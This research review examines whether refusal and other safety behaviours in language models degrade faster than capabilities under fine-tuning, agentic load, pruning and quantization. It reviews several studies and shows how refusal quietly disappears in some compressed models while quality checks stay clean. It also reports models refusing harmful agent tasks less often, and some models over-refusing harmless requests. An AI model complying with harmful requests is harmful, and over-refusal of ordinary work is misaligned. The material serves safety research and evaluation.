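| Elasticity | After harmless training, answers to harmful requests move towards those of the base model |

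A researcher could test the first two predictions by saving a model every few steps while training it with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. The test should measure the loss on safe answers, because refusal rates can jump even when the underlying change is smooth. The harmless habit proposed earlier as a comparison would help test elasticity, because the theory predicts that the habit will fade about as fast as refusal.

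Scarce capacity could still increase direct overlap, because features in a crowded layer have to share directions. Researchers could test this by training networks of several widths on the same data and comparing harmless updates of equal length. If a smaller share of the update fell in the sensitive directions of wider networks, and their safety behaviours weakened less, crowding would be a likely contributor. If the share did not change with width, the overlap would have to come from something else, such as the low-rank weights that Peng and colleagues describe.

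## Whether safety degrades before other behaviours

None of the theories of why fine-tuning weakens refusal requires safety to degrade before other behaviours, so only direct comparisons can show whether it does.

A fair comparison needs equal amounts of data, the same answer format and the same training settings for both behaviours, and a model that starts out about equally poor at both. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on safety first and another on the other behaviour first, and compare how much of its first behaviour each copy loses. If they only trained safety first, a large loss could mean that the safety behaviour is fragile, or just that training on the second task is unusually destructive.

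### Safety and capability in both orders

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, by Megan Ung and colleagues at Meta, comes closest to such a test. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on one task and then on another, with 2,261 examples and 100 training steps per task, and averaged results over three runs. They didn't use the chat version because it might refuse some of the questions, so the study covers safety behaviours other than refusal.

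The three capability tasks were ARC (school science questions with four options), CommonsenseQA (five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no). The safety tasks were:

- **ToxiGenQA**, in which the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic.
- **BBQ**, a test of social bias with three options. In some questions the text doesn't give enough information, and the right choice is an option such as "Can't answer".
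- **SaFeRDialogues**, in which the model learns to respond gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on each task when it learned that task first and the other one second. The last two columns are an original calculation from the published accuracies. They give the loss as a share of what the model could have lost before reaching chance,

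(a_before − a_after)/(a_before − c),

where a is accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing. SaFeRDialogues has no such chance level.

| Capability task | Safety task | Capability: points lost | Safety: points lost | Capability: share lost | Safety: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 17% |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 | 2% | 67% |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 | – | – |
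| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 | 0% | 10% |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 | 34% | 72% |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 | – | – |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 | 84% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 | 67% | 21% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 | – | – |

The safety task lost more points than the capability task in all nine pairs, averaging a loss of 17.9 points against 3.8. But losses varied widely within each group. SaFeRDialogues, a safety task, never lost more than 4.4 points, while CommonsenseQA, a capability task, lost 16.9 after training on BBQ.

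Measuring losses as shares of the margin above guessing also changes one of the six comparisons. The model reached at most 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing gives 50%, so it had 11 points to lose. Training on BBQ afterwards removed two thirds of that margin, whereas BBQ lost a fifth of its margin when the order was reversed. Safety still lost the larger share in the other five pairs.

Ung and colleagues link these differences to curvature. After training on each task alone, they used 50 training examples to estimate how sharply the loss curved in the direction of greatest curvature. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in markedly sharper minima than training on the capability tasks, but training on SaFeRDialogues did not. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but sharpness explains why SaFeRDialogues lasted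 better than the other two safety tasks, a difference that their shared category cannot explain.

The loss was also uneven across demographic groups. The researchers define biased forgetting for a group g as

biased forgetting = (points lost on questions about g) − (points lost on average).

The largest value was 10.1 points, when training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed ToxiGenQA. Some group must always lose the most, so a positive maximum means little by itself. Better evidence is that the same groups were repeatedly among the worst affected. Among the 13 groups in ToxiGenQA, statements about Muslims lost the most after all three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were also often among the five worst affected. In BBQ, questions about age and disability were among the four worst affected of nine categories each time. An average safety score can therefore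 hide a much larger loss for particular groups.

### Format, prior knowledge and weak learning

The two question-based safety tasks each lost most after the capability tasks whose answers most resembled their own. BBQ, which is answered with a letter, lost 43 and 47 points after the two capability tasks answered the same way, but only 14 after the yes/no task. ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers like the yes/no task, lost 38 points after that task and 7 or less after the others. The safety tasks may have been more fragile because they taught the model unfamiliar ways of answering, but that can't explain the result for BBQ, since its answers end with the same sentence as ARC's, "The best answer is" followed by a letter.

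A conflict between the tasks could explain the BBQ result. In ARC and CommonsenseQA, one of the listed answers is always right, so training on them may teach the model never to choose "Can't answer". If half of the BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, as in the training set, a model that never chose this option but got all the other questions right would score 50%. The actual scores after the two lettered tasks were 55% and 51%. Ung and colleagues also report that the model generally did much worse on the questions with missing information. Training in the reverse order doesn't create this conflict, because science questions don't offer a "Can't answer" option.

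Prior knowledge is a more serious problem for the comparison. Llama 2's pre-training data included plenty of science and common sense, so fine-tuning on ARC probably taught it little more than how to present an answer. It may have learned much more of BBQ and ToxiGenQA from the 2,261 examples. Safety would then degrade more because the model had learned it more recently. The CommonsenseQA 2.0 results give some support to this view. The model had learned this capability least well, and lost most of its margin on it after two of the three safety tasks.

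After the model had learned a safety task and then a capability, retraining it on 5% of the original safety data nearly restored its safety score. This suggests that much of the apparent loss was a failure to use what the model had learned. The researchers didn't run the same test on forgotten capabilities.

The tasks may also have had unequal amounts of training data. An appendix lists 6,306 examples for SaFeRDialogues and about 2,240 for each other task, which could partly explain why the dialogue behaviour lasted so well. The dialogue score also comes from an automatic toxicity classifier, so a model could stop giving graceful replies and still score well by being polite.

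A later study, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), builds on this work by training on three varied downstream tasks in all six possible orders. This can show whether task order affects how much safety survives. Researchers would still need to compare safety with a capability the model learned equally late to find out whether safety is especially fragile.

### Forgetting by type of skill

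Broader studies measure many abilities before and after further training. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They report each change as a percentage of the original score.

After preference training (DPO) on the legal mixture, refusal of unsafe requests was among the more fragile behaviours in the Llama models but among the more stable in the Qwen models. The Llama models' refusal score fell by 7.1%, compared with 1.2% for reasoning. The Qwen models' refusal score fell by 1.1%, compared with 5.3% for using software tools. Multilingual ability fell by around 9% in some cases.

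Instruction tuning did more damage overall. Thede and colleagues found that style and length changed most within default behaviour, a category that includes refusing unsafe requests. Verbosity fell by 36% in the Llama models and 39% in the Gemma models. Shorter answers may suit some users, so this isn't necessarily a loss. The Llama models' score for following instructions also fell by 13.5%, which is a clearer loss. Models learn to follow instructions at about the same stage as they learn to refuse, so this drop suggests that late-learned behaviours in general are fragile. Further training can also increase refusals. When a prompt was missing its question, the Gemma models' tendency to attempt an answer fell by 55%.

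Averages can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some answers and gain others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared individual multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Some of those early answers were lucky guesses, so they subtracted an estimate of this effect:

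F_true = F − (1 − a_pre)(1 − a_post)/(k − 1).

F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, the correction is 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

Twelve reasoning models built from chat models forgot between 0.9% and 19.5% of a group of safety questions, which cover ethics, law, truthfulness and harmful content. This was higher than the figure for all questions in only four models. But the models had known fewer of the safety answers to begin with. As a share of what each model could have forgotten, the safety loss was higher than the overall loss in eight models and equal in one. Safety was not the worst affected of the nine groups by either measure. The worst affected group by the second measure was usually "culture",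 which consists of questions about sport and film recommendations.

Harmon and colleagues tested knowledge about safety, which is different from refusing a harmful request. They also noticed that some models trained on code stopped following the answer format, for instance by putting answers inside Python code. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be another loss of instruction following.

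In some experiments safety held up while capabilities fell. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on code caused heavy forgetting in maths, science questions and database queries but could leave safety unaffected. The safety test was AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests that chat models refuse easily, so it might have missed a small loss. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), a model got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension over a series of tasks while its measured preference for stereotypes fell from 63.4% to 55.8%. This could be a real improvement, but if random choices would score 50%, as is common in such tests, a model that was getting worse at language would also move towards 50% and look less biased.

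How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the settings that maximised the new skill, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered tool-use scores by about 1 point but preserved 9.3 more points of earlier abilities on average. A comparison at a single aggressive setting can therefore make a behaviour look far more fragile than it would be under gentler settings.

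The choice of tests may also make safety look unusually fragile. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) included two safety tests alongside maths, general knowledge and instruction following because fine-tuning often erodes safety. Choosing tests because a loss is expected is a sensible way to look for forgetting, but it biases the comparison between safety and capabilities if the capability tests are chosen for other reasons.

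Safety often degrades more than capabilities that are well established from pre-training, but there is little evidence that it degrades more than other behaviours the model learned equally late or equally weakly.

### Which behaviour fails earlier

Most of these studies compare a model before and after training, so they can't show which behaviour failed first. A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tracked a capability and a refusal behaviour during training. Its author taught both to a tiny transformer, then trained it on an unrelated task in three runs. Accuracy on the capability fell below 90% within 10 to 20 steps, while the refusal lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps.

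Inside the network, the refusal had been weakening long before it failed. Its margin, the gap between the model's raw scores for refusing and complying, halved every 40 to 150 steps. A behaviour with a large margin can lose much of it before anything changes in the output. For example, suppose two margins both halve every 100 steps and each behaviour fails when its margin reaches 1. A margin that starts at 2 lasts 100 steps, while one that starts at 10 lasts

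100 × log₂(10) ≈ 332 steps.

The two behaviours erode at the same rate, but one takes more than three times as long to fail. The order of failure may therefore depend more on how strongly the model learned each behaviour than on the kind of behaviour. The forum author offers a similar explanation. At the start of the new training, the gradient of the refusal loss was about 300 times smaller than the gradient of the capability loss, which suggests that the model had learned the refusal much more firmly.

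This is weak evidence about real chat models. The network had only one artificial refusal and one capability, with different criteria for failure. The three runs had nearly identical set-ups, yet the refusal lasted almost ten times as long in one run as in another. The experiment does show that the mechanics of training don't force refusal to fail before the capability.

The evidence from larger models is also limited. Vishnubhotla and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both describe early losses of safety, but neither study compares refusal with an equally new capability over the same steps. It is therefore unclear whether safety generally degrades before other behaviours.

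### Losses that general scores miss

Safety can fall while general quality scores hold. Two studies of s1.1, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, together provide an example. On the questions used by Harmon and colleagues, the model forgot 3.9% but gained 6.2%, after correcting for guessing. It also gained slightly more than it lost on the questions about safety. But Cho and colleagues found that the same kind of training more than quadrupled the harm rate. A developer who tested only knowledge would have seen a modest improvement and missed the increase in harm.

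Other behaviours can also decline unnoticed. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* improved slightly on general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

### Complex tasks at run time

Safety can also weaken without further training. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents either chose their own tools or were given the right tool for each step. All eight models refused harmful tasks less often when they had to choose the tools themselves. In the most extreme case, the refusal rate was 27% when the model chose its tools and 70% when it was given them. The researchers conclude that under heavy demands, safety "is often the first casualty".

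The weights were the same in both conditions, so nothing had overwritten the refusal, and the model refused again when the task became simpler. Competition for weights happens during training and changes later behaviour, whereas load at run time affects only the computation for the current task. That load could still cause a shortage of dimensions, which are another kind of capacity. In the toy models of superposition, features interfere more when many are present at once, so the features of a complicated plan might interfere with those that represent signs of harm. Ma and colleagues did not look inside the models, so this is only a possibility.

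There are simpler explanations too. Receiving the right tools may make the purpose of a harmful task more obvious. It also made some models more cautious in general, and GPT-5-Mini's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 10% to 35%. Longer tasks did not consistently reduce refusals either. Some models refused more often on the longest tasks, which the researchers attribute to planning failures that look like refusals. The study shows that refusal can depend on the demands of a task, but calling safety the "first casualty" goes beyond the evidence, because that claim requires a comparison with how other behaviours decline under the same load.

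## What pruning and quantization remove first

Compression can harm a network's performance on its rarest cases even when average accuracy holds up. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues showed this with image classifiers that they had pruned by setting many of the weights to zero. Overall accuracy held up well, but performance dropped far more on a small group of images than on the rest. These images were often atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), the same researchers later found that compression also widened gaps between well-represented and under-represented groups of people.

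Harmful requests are rare in a language model's training data, so refusal might disappear in the same way.

### Rounding weights and removing them

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The developer chooses a step size s and an offset z, then moves each weight x to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z.

Four bits allow 16 grid points. With a step of s = 0.1 and a zero point of z = 0, the grid can run from −0.8 to 0.7, and the weights 0.37, −0.12 and 0.04 round to 0.4, −0.1 and 0. Eight bits allow 256 points, which over roughly the same range reduces the step to 0.00625 and the largest rounding error from 0.05 to about 0.003.

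Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others alone. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, here 0.04. A popular method called Wanda also considers how strong each weight's input usually is. It removes the weights with the lowest scores

|W_ij| · ‖x_j‖,

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖x_j‖ is the typical size of that input over a sample of ordinary text. If the input to the 0.04 weight is ten times as strong as the other two, the scores are 0.37, 0.12 and 0.4, and Wanda removes −0.12 instead.

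Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical (root-mean-square) size of its input, which could lead it to remove weights that refusal depends on. Suppose one input signals a harmful request and has the value 1 at one token in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 1 at every token. Their typical sizes are 0.01 and 1. A weight of 0.5 on the harm signal then scores 0.005, and a weight of 0.04 on the common signal scores 0.04, so Wanda removes the harm signal's weight first. Real networks usually spread a signal over many inputs, so the effect is less clear-cut than in this invented example.

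Pruning reduces capacity in parameters and quantization reduces it in bits, but both are imperfect tests of what a network loses when capacity is limited. Rounding adds an error to nearly every weight, which can flip a close decision even if the remaining bits could store the behaviour. A network trained at the smaller size could drop the features that help it least, whereas a compressed one can't reallocate its remaining capacity and loses whatever the procedure damages. The damage may also depend on how long the model trained relative to its size.

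### The 2026 quantization audit

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from four families with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The study compared 45 compressed versions with the most precise available version of the same model.

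Most of the quantized models used GGUF, a family of formats for running models on personal computers, at levels from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights in 4 bits and use sample text to choose the rounding. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

In nine cases, which Kadadekar calls hidden-danger cases, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. Mistral-7B at about 2 bits would have been a tenth, but its quality fell slightly too much.

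| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

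Quality and refusal fell together in both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

The next table gives the results by format. Its last column shows the largest change in refusal for any model, this time as labelled by a judge model.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden-danger cases | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
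| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Milder GGUF formats barely affected refusal. The table is also evidence against a simple shortage of bits as the cause, because AWQ and GPTQ did far more damage at 4 bits than GGUF did at 4 or even 2. The difference must come from the methods or from how Kadadekar ran them.

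The way Kadadekar ran the models may explain these results, since it is odd for a model's quality to rise by more than 8 points after it loses most of its precision. The GGUF versions also ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ versions, and a small difference in how the software formats a request could change both scores. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ did little harm to larger models. Gemma-7B answered 92.9% of harmful prompts safely before quantization, 93.7% after AWQ and 93.4% after GPTQ. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6%, a change smaller than the spread between repeated runs. A third method, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of Gemma's answers invalid, which any quality check would catch. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that quantization can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it.

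The measured change in refusals also depends on how refusals are counted. The drops in the first table seem to have been measured by matching standard refusal phrases, since the judge model found smaller maximum changes. By the judge's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama case would not reach the 10-point threshold. But when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that all ten cases kept their classification. The largest losses are too big for the choice of judge to explain.

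Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across each model's formats. Every one of the 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For example, the correlation between BERTScore and refusal was positive in three models and negative in the other three. This is good evidence against using quality as a stand-in for safety, but it is not evidence that the relation reverses between models. If the two were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and six models would show a mix of signs about 97% of the time.

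The refusal direction stayed almost intact, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in the versions that kept refusing. Cosine similarity does not measure a signal's strength, so the refusal signal could shrink by half without changing the result. Later layers might also respond less reliably to an intact signal. Either change would let refusal fail without erasing what the model knows about harm.

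### Pruning and quantization compared in one model

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Elluru, Singh and colleagues compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They tested it on 420 harmful inputs, with the harm in either the text or the image. A judge model separated real refusals from broken answers, which can look like refusals.

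| Compression | Complied | Refused | Broken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights removed | 61.6% | 37.0% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 62.3% | 35.6% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 64.4% | 31.7% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 64.2% | 33.9% | 1.9% |

Pruning half the weights nearly halved the refusal rate, yet the model complied less often because many of its answers were unintelligible. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would conclude that heavy pruning had made the model safer. Among the intelligible answers, refusals fell from 39% to 28%.

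Elluru and colleagues say that pruning and quantization fail differently. The table only partly supports this, because the quantized model's behaviour falls between that of the models with 20% and 30% of their weights removed. Quantization differs most clearly from 50% pruning, which is simply a harsher treatment. Quantization saves much more memory for the same loss. It cut the memory for the weights by about 75%, while the scattered zeros left by pruning save no space in standard file formats. Rath and Maliakkal found that Mistral-7B took up 14.5 GB both before and after pruning.

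Pruning and quantization differ more clearly in their effects on a model's internal features. Elluru and colleagues used a crosscoder to match features in a smaller LLaVA model before and after compression. Pruning kept 92% of the features but rotated many of them, with an average cosine of 0.47 between old and new directions. Quantization kept only 76%, with an average cosine of 0.73. These figures come from the vision part of the model as it answered questions about colour and size, so their connection to refusal is uncertain.

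To find the parts of the larger model that refusal depends on, the researchers also ranked its components by how strongly each affected the choice between refusing and complying, then pruned the top 30 at 50%. The refusal rate fell to 32.5%. Pruning random sets of 30 components lowered it to 32.6% on average, so the top-ranked components mattered no more than others. Pruning the 51 remaining components lowered it further, to 27.7%, and broke 12.6% of the answers.

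This is consistent with the finding by Wei and colleagues that removing about 3% of a model's weights can end most refusals. They selected individual weights and excluded those that general ability also depends on, while a whole attention head or layer contains both kinds. LLaVA also refused only 39% of harmful inputs at the start, so its refusal rate had less room to fall.

### Bias under pruning

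Rath and Maliakkal tested a different safety behaviour, admitting that a question can't be answered. They used 12,148 of the BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Their stereotype score is the share of answers that pick the stereotyped option. A perfect model scores 0, and random guessing among the three options scores 0.33. They compared this score with perplexity, which is commonly used to check compressed models and is better when lower.

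| Model | Stereotype score, unpruned | After 50% Wanda pruning | After 70% | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 46.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 27.6% |

When Wanda pruned 50% of Mistral's weights, the model's perplexity hardly changed, but its stereotype score rose by 84%, to well above chance. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active in ordinary text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. They call this the "Smart Pruning Paradox" because random pruning also ruined the models' language, which made the damage obvious.

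However, the evidence for the paradox comes from only one of the three models. At 50%, the other two showed no more bias than before, although their perplexity rose much more. The results at 70% are harder to interpret because Gemma's score there equals random guessing. Rath and Maliakkal report that 48% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at that level, but they count a question as biased if the model picks the stereotype in at least one of five runs. A model that guessed at random in every run would meet that standard on 87% of questions, so much of the apparent new bias could be random guessing.

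Quantization can change individual answers with little effect on the average score. Rath and Maliakkal describe a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while overall scores shifted by less than 2%. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones, as one would expect if rounding mainly changes close decisions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that its automatic judge overcounted changes on some tests, so the switching rates for those tests are upper limits.

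### Compression that tries to preserve alignment

Standard quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs on sample text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, nothing in this objective specifically protects refusal. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a term that does. Their method adjusts each layer before rounding in a way that leaves its exact output unchanged but makes it easier to round. To choose the adjustments, it minimises

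L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_q) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_q),

where p_chat, p_base and p_q are the next-token probabilities of the chat model, its base version and the quantized model. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 after some request and the chat model gives it 0.01, the second term discourages the quantized model from drifting back towards 0.4.

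The push can go too far, because the loss can keep falling as the quantized model's probability for such a token approaches zero. With α = 1 and the loss computed over the whole vocabulary, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Wee and colleagues therefore apply the first term only to the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second only to the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. With these limits and the same α, perplexity was 8.4.

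On SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safety, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 at full precision. With both weights and activations stored in 4 bits, it scored 57.5 using the best existing method and 60.1 using the new one. General accuracy was about the same with both methods. The gains on two other models were under 1 point. Part of the Llama gain may be luck, since the model scored 60.1 at α = 0.75 but 58.1 at 0.5 and 59.0 at 1. The new method needs no safety data, but it needs the base model, which developers don't always release.

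Pruning can protect chosen weights more directly. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses, as the model runs, which parts of each layer to skip. When a request resembles known harmful prompts, the method keeps the parts that are most active on such prompts. With 30% pruned, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% under the ordinary version of the method and 32% under random pruning. In *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), adding a bias term to a standard pruning objective also reduced unsafe answers in three model families.

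Whether pruning increases or decreases refusal depends heavily on which weights the developer removes. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights identified as contributing to unsafe answers, and refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

### Whether refusal is lost first

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of different behaviours in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of each ability survived, as a share of the original score after subtracting the score expected by chance.

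| Ability | Share kept, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0% to 5% |
| School maths | 0% to 7% |
| Structured output | 4% to 49% |
| General knowledge | −5% to 68% |
| Safety | 29% to 64% |
| Following instructions | 20% to 66% |

Pruning damaged safety less than most other abilities, but the damage was still serious. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and only 29% to 51% afterwards.

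The order in which abilities seem to fail partly reflects how they are tested. A function call has to be exactly right, and a maths answer needs a long chain of correct steps. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole chain 8% of the time. A refusal needs only one recognisable phrase near the beginning. The same damage can therefore lower a maths score much more than a refusal score.

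Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on a million tokens, split equally among six kinds of data, including safety. The safety score, which averages refusal of unsafe requests and compliance with harmless ones, returned to between 96% and 104% of its original value. Maths recovered only 15% to 38%. The smaller networks evidently had room for refusal, so pruning must have damaged it in some way other than by reducing capacity. But when retrained without safety data, the Qwen model refused only 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% before pruning. It also refused just 6% of harmless requests, down from 51%, so part of what it had lost was over-refusal.

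Compression does not consistently reduce safety more than general accuracy. In tests by Wee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points on safety and 2.7 on general accuracy under the best existing method, while Llama-2-7B lost 1.1 and 2.2. The size of the safety loss is also hard to predict from the number of bits or weights removed.

The loss of refusal is unusually easy to miss because the usual checks don't test for it. Kadadekar's 735 quality prompts cover tasks such as summarising, coding and answering questions, and a model can do all of these well after it has stopped refusing. A developer would soon notice that a model can no longer call functions, but would have to send it harmful requests to discover that it no longer refuses them. Kadadekar proposes a warning sign that is easy to compute, based on how the openings and length of refusals change. It flagged all ten dangerous or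 nearly dangerous cases and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions, but its settings came from those same 45 versions and would need recalibrating for others.

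## Whether larger models keep their safety training better

If refusal weakens because a model has too little capacity for all its behaviours, larger models should keep it better. Comparing models of different sizes is therefore the most direct test of this explanation, but other things usually change along with size, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### What extra width does to overlap

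In the toy models, the squared overlaps between d directions in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Dividing this by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives an average of at least

(d − m)/(m(d − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves this minimum, almost regardless of how many features the layer stores.

For example, widening a layer from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions lowers the typical overlap from about 0.022 to 0.016. Suppose 50 other features are present at strength 1, and their overlaps with the harm feature have random signs. The typical cross-talk in the harm feature's readout then falls from 0.16 to 0.11, while the signal stays at 1.

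*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this relation in four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between vectors in each model's output layer fell roughly as 1/m. Those vectors represent tokens, so the result doesn't directly cover the features behind refusal.

Liu and colleagues estimate, using data from the Chinchilla models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, that the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the model's width. At that rate, doubling the width takes 5.7 times as many parameters, and doubling the parameters lowers squared overlaps by only about 24%.

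Rare features may not benefit in the same way as common ones. In the toy networks, the most frequent features had squared overlaps near 1/m, where m is the network's width, while less frequent ones overlapped more. A network can fit at most about m²/2 directions spaced this evenly, so doubling the width quadruples that number. A harm feature that was crowded in one model might therefore have enough room in a wider one. But a wider model may also represent more features, which would add cross-talk. The theory predicts that size should help refusal, but it doesn't predict by how much.

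### How many bits a parameter can store

Capacity in bits can be compared directly with the size of a safety dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The paper calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the dataset with the trained model. As the dataset grew, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

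Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts that a model had seen 1,000 times each, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Even the lowest figure leaves plenty of room for safety data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 safety examples of 200 tokens each. At 20 bits per token, enough to pick one token out of a million, the dataset would take 40 million bits to store. A model with 8 billion parameters could store 6.4 billion bits at 0.8 bits per parameter, so memorising every example would take about 0.6% of its capacity. Learning to refuse should take less capacity, because a general rule is shorter than a list of examples.

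By the same calculation, a lack of storage is unlikely to explain the damage from fine-tuning. At 200 tokens each, 100 Alpaca examples contain at most 400,000 bits, or about 0.006% of that capacity, so storing them could not have required the space that refusal occupied. Yet Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 such examples made Llama-3.1-8B comply with most harmful requests.

This doesn't mean that the model had empty space. Morris and colleagues note that a recent 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 of those tokens, so it has to discard almost all the detail. In their experiments on real text, models that reached this limit memorised less about individual examples and learned more general patterns. A model can therefore be full by this measure and still learn to refuse. These estimates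 also cover only storage, and a model could have too few weights available to compute whether a request is harmful.

### Comparisons across model sizes

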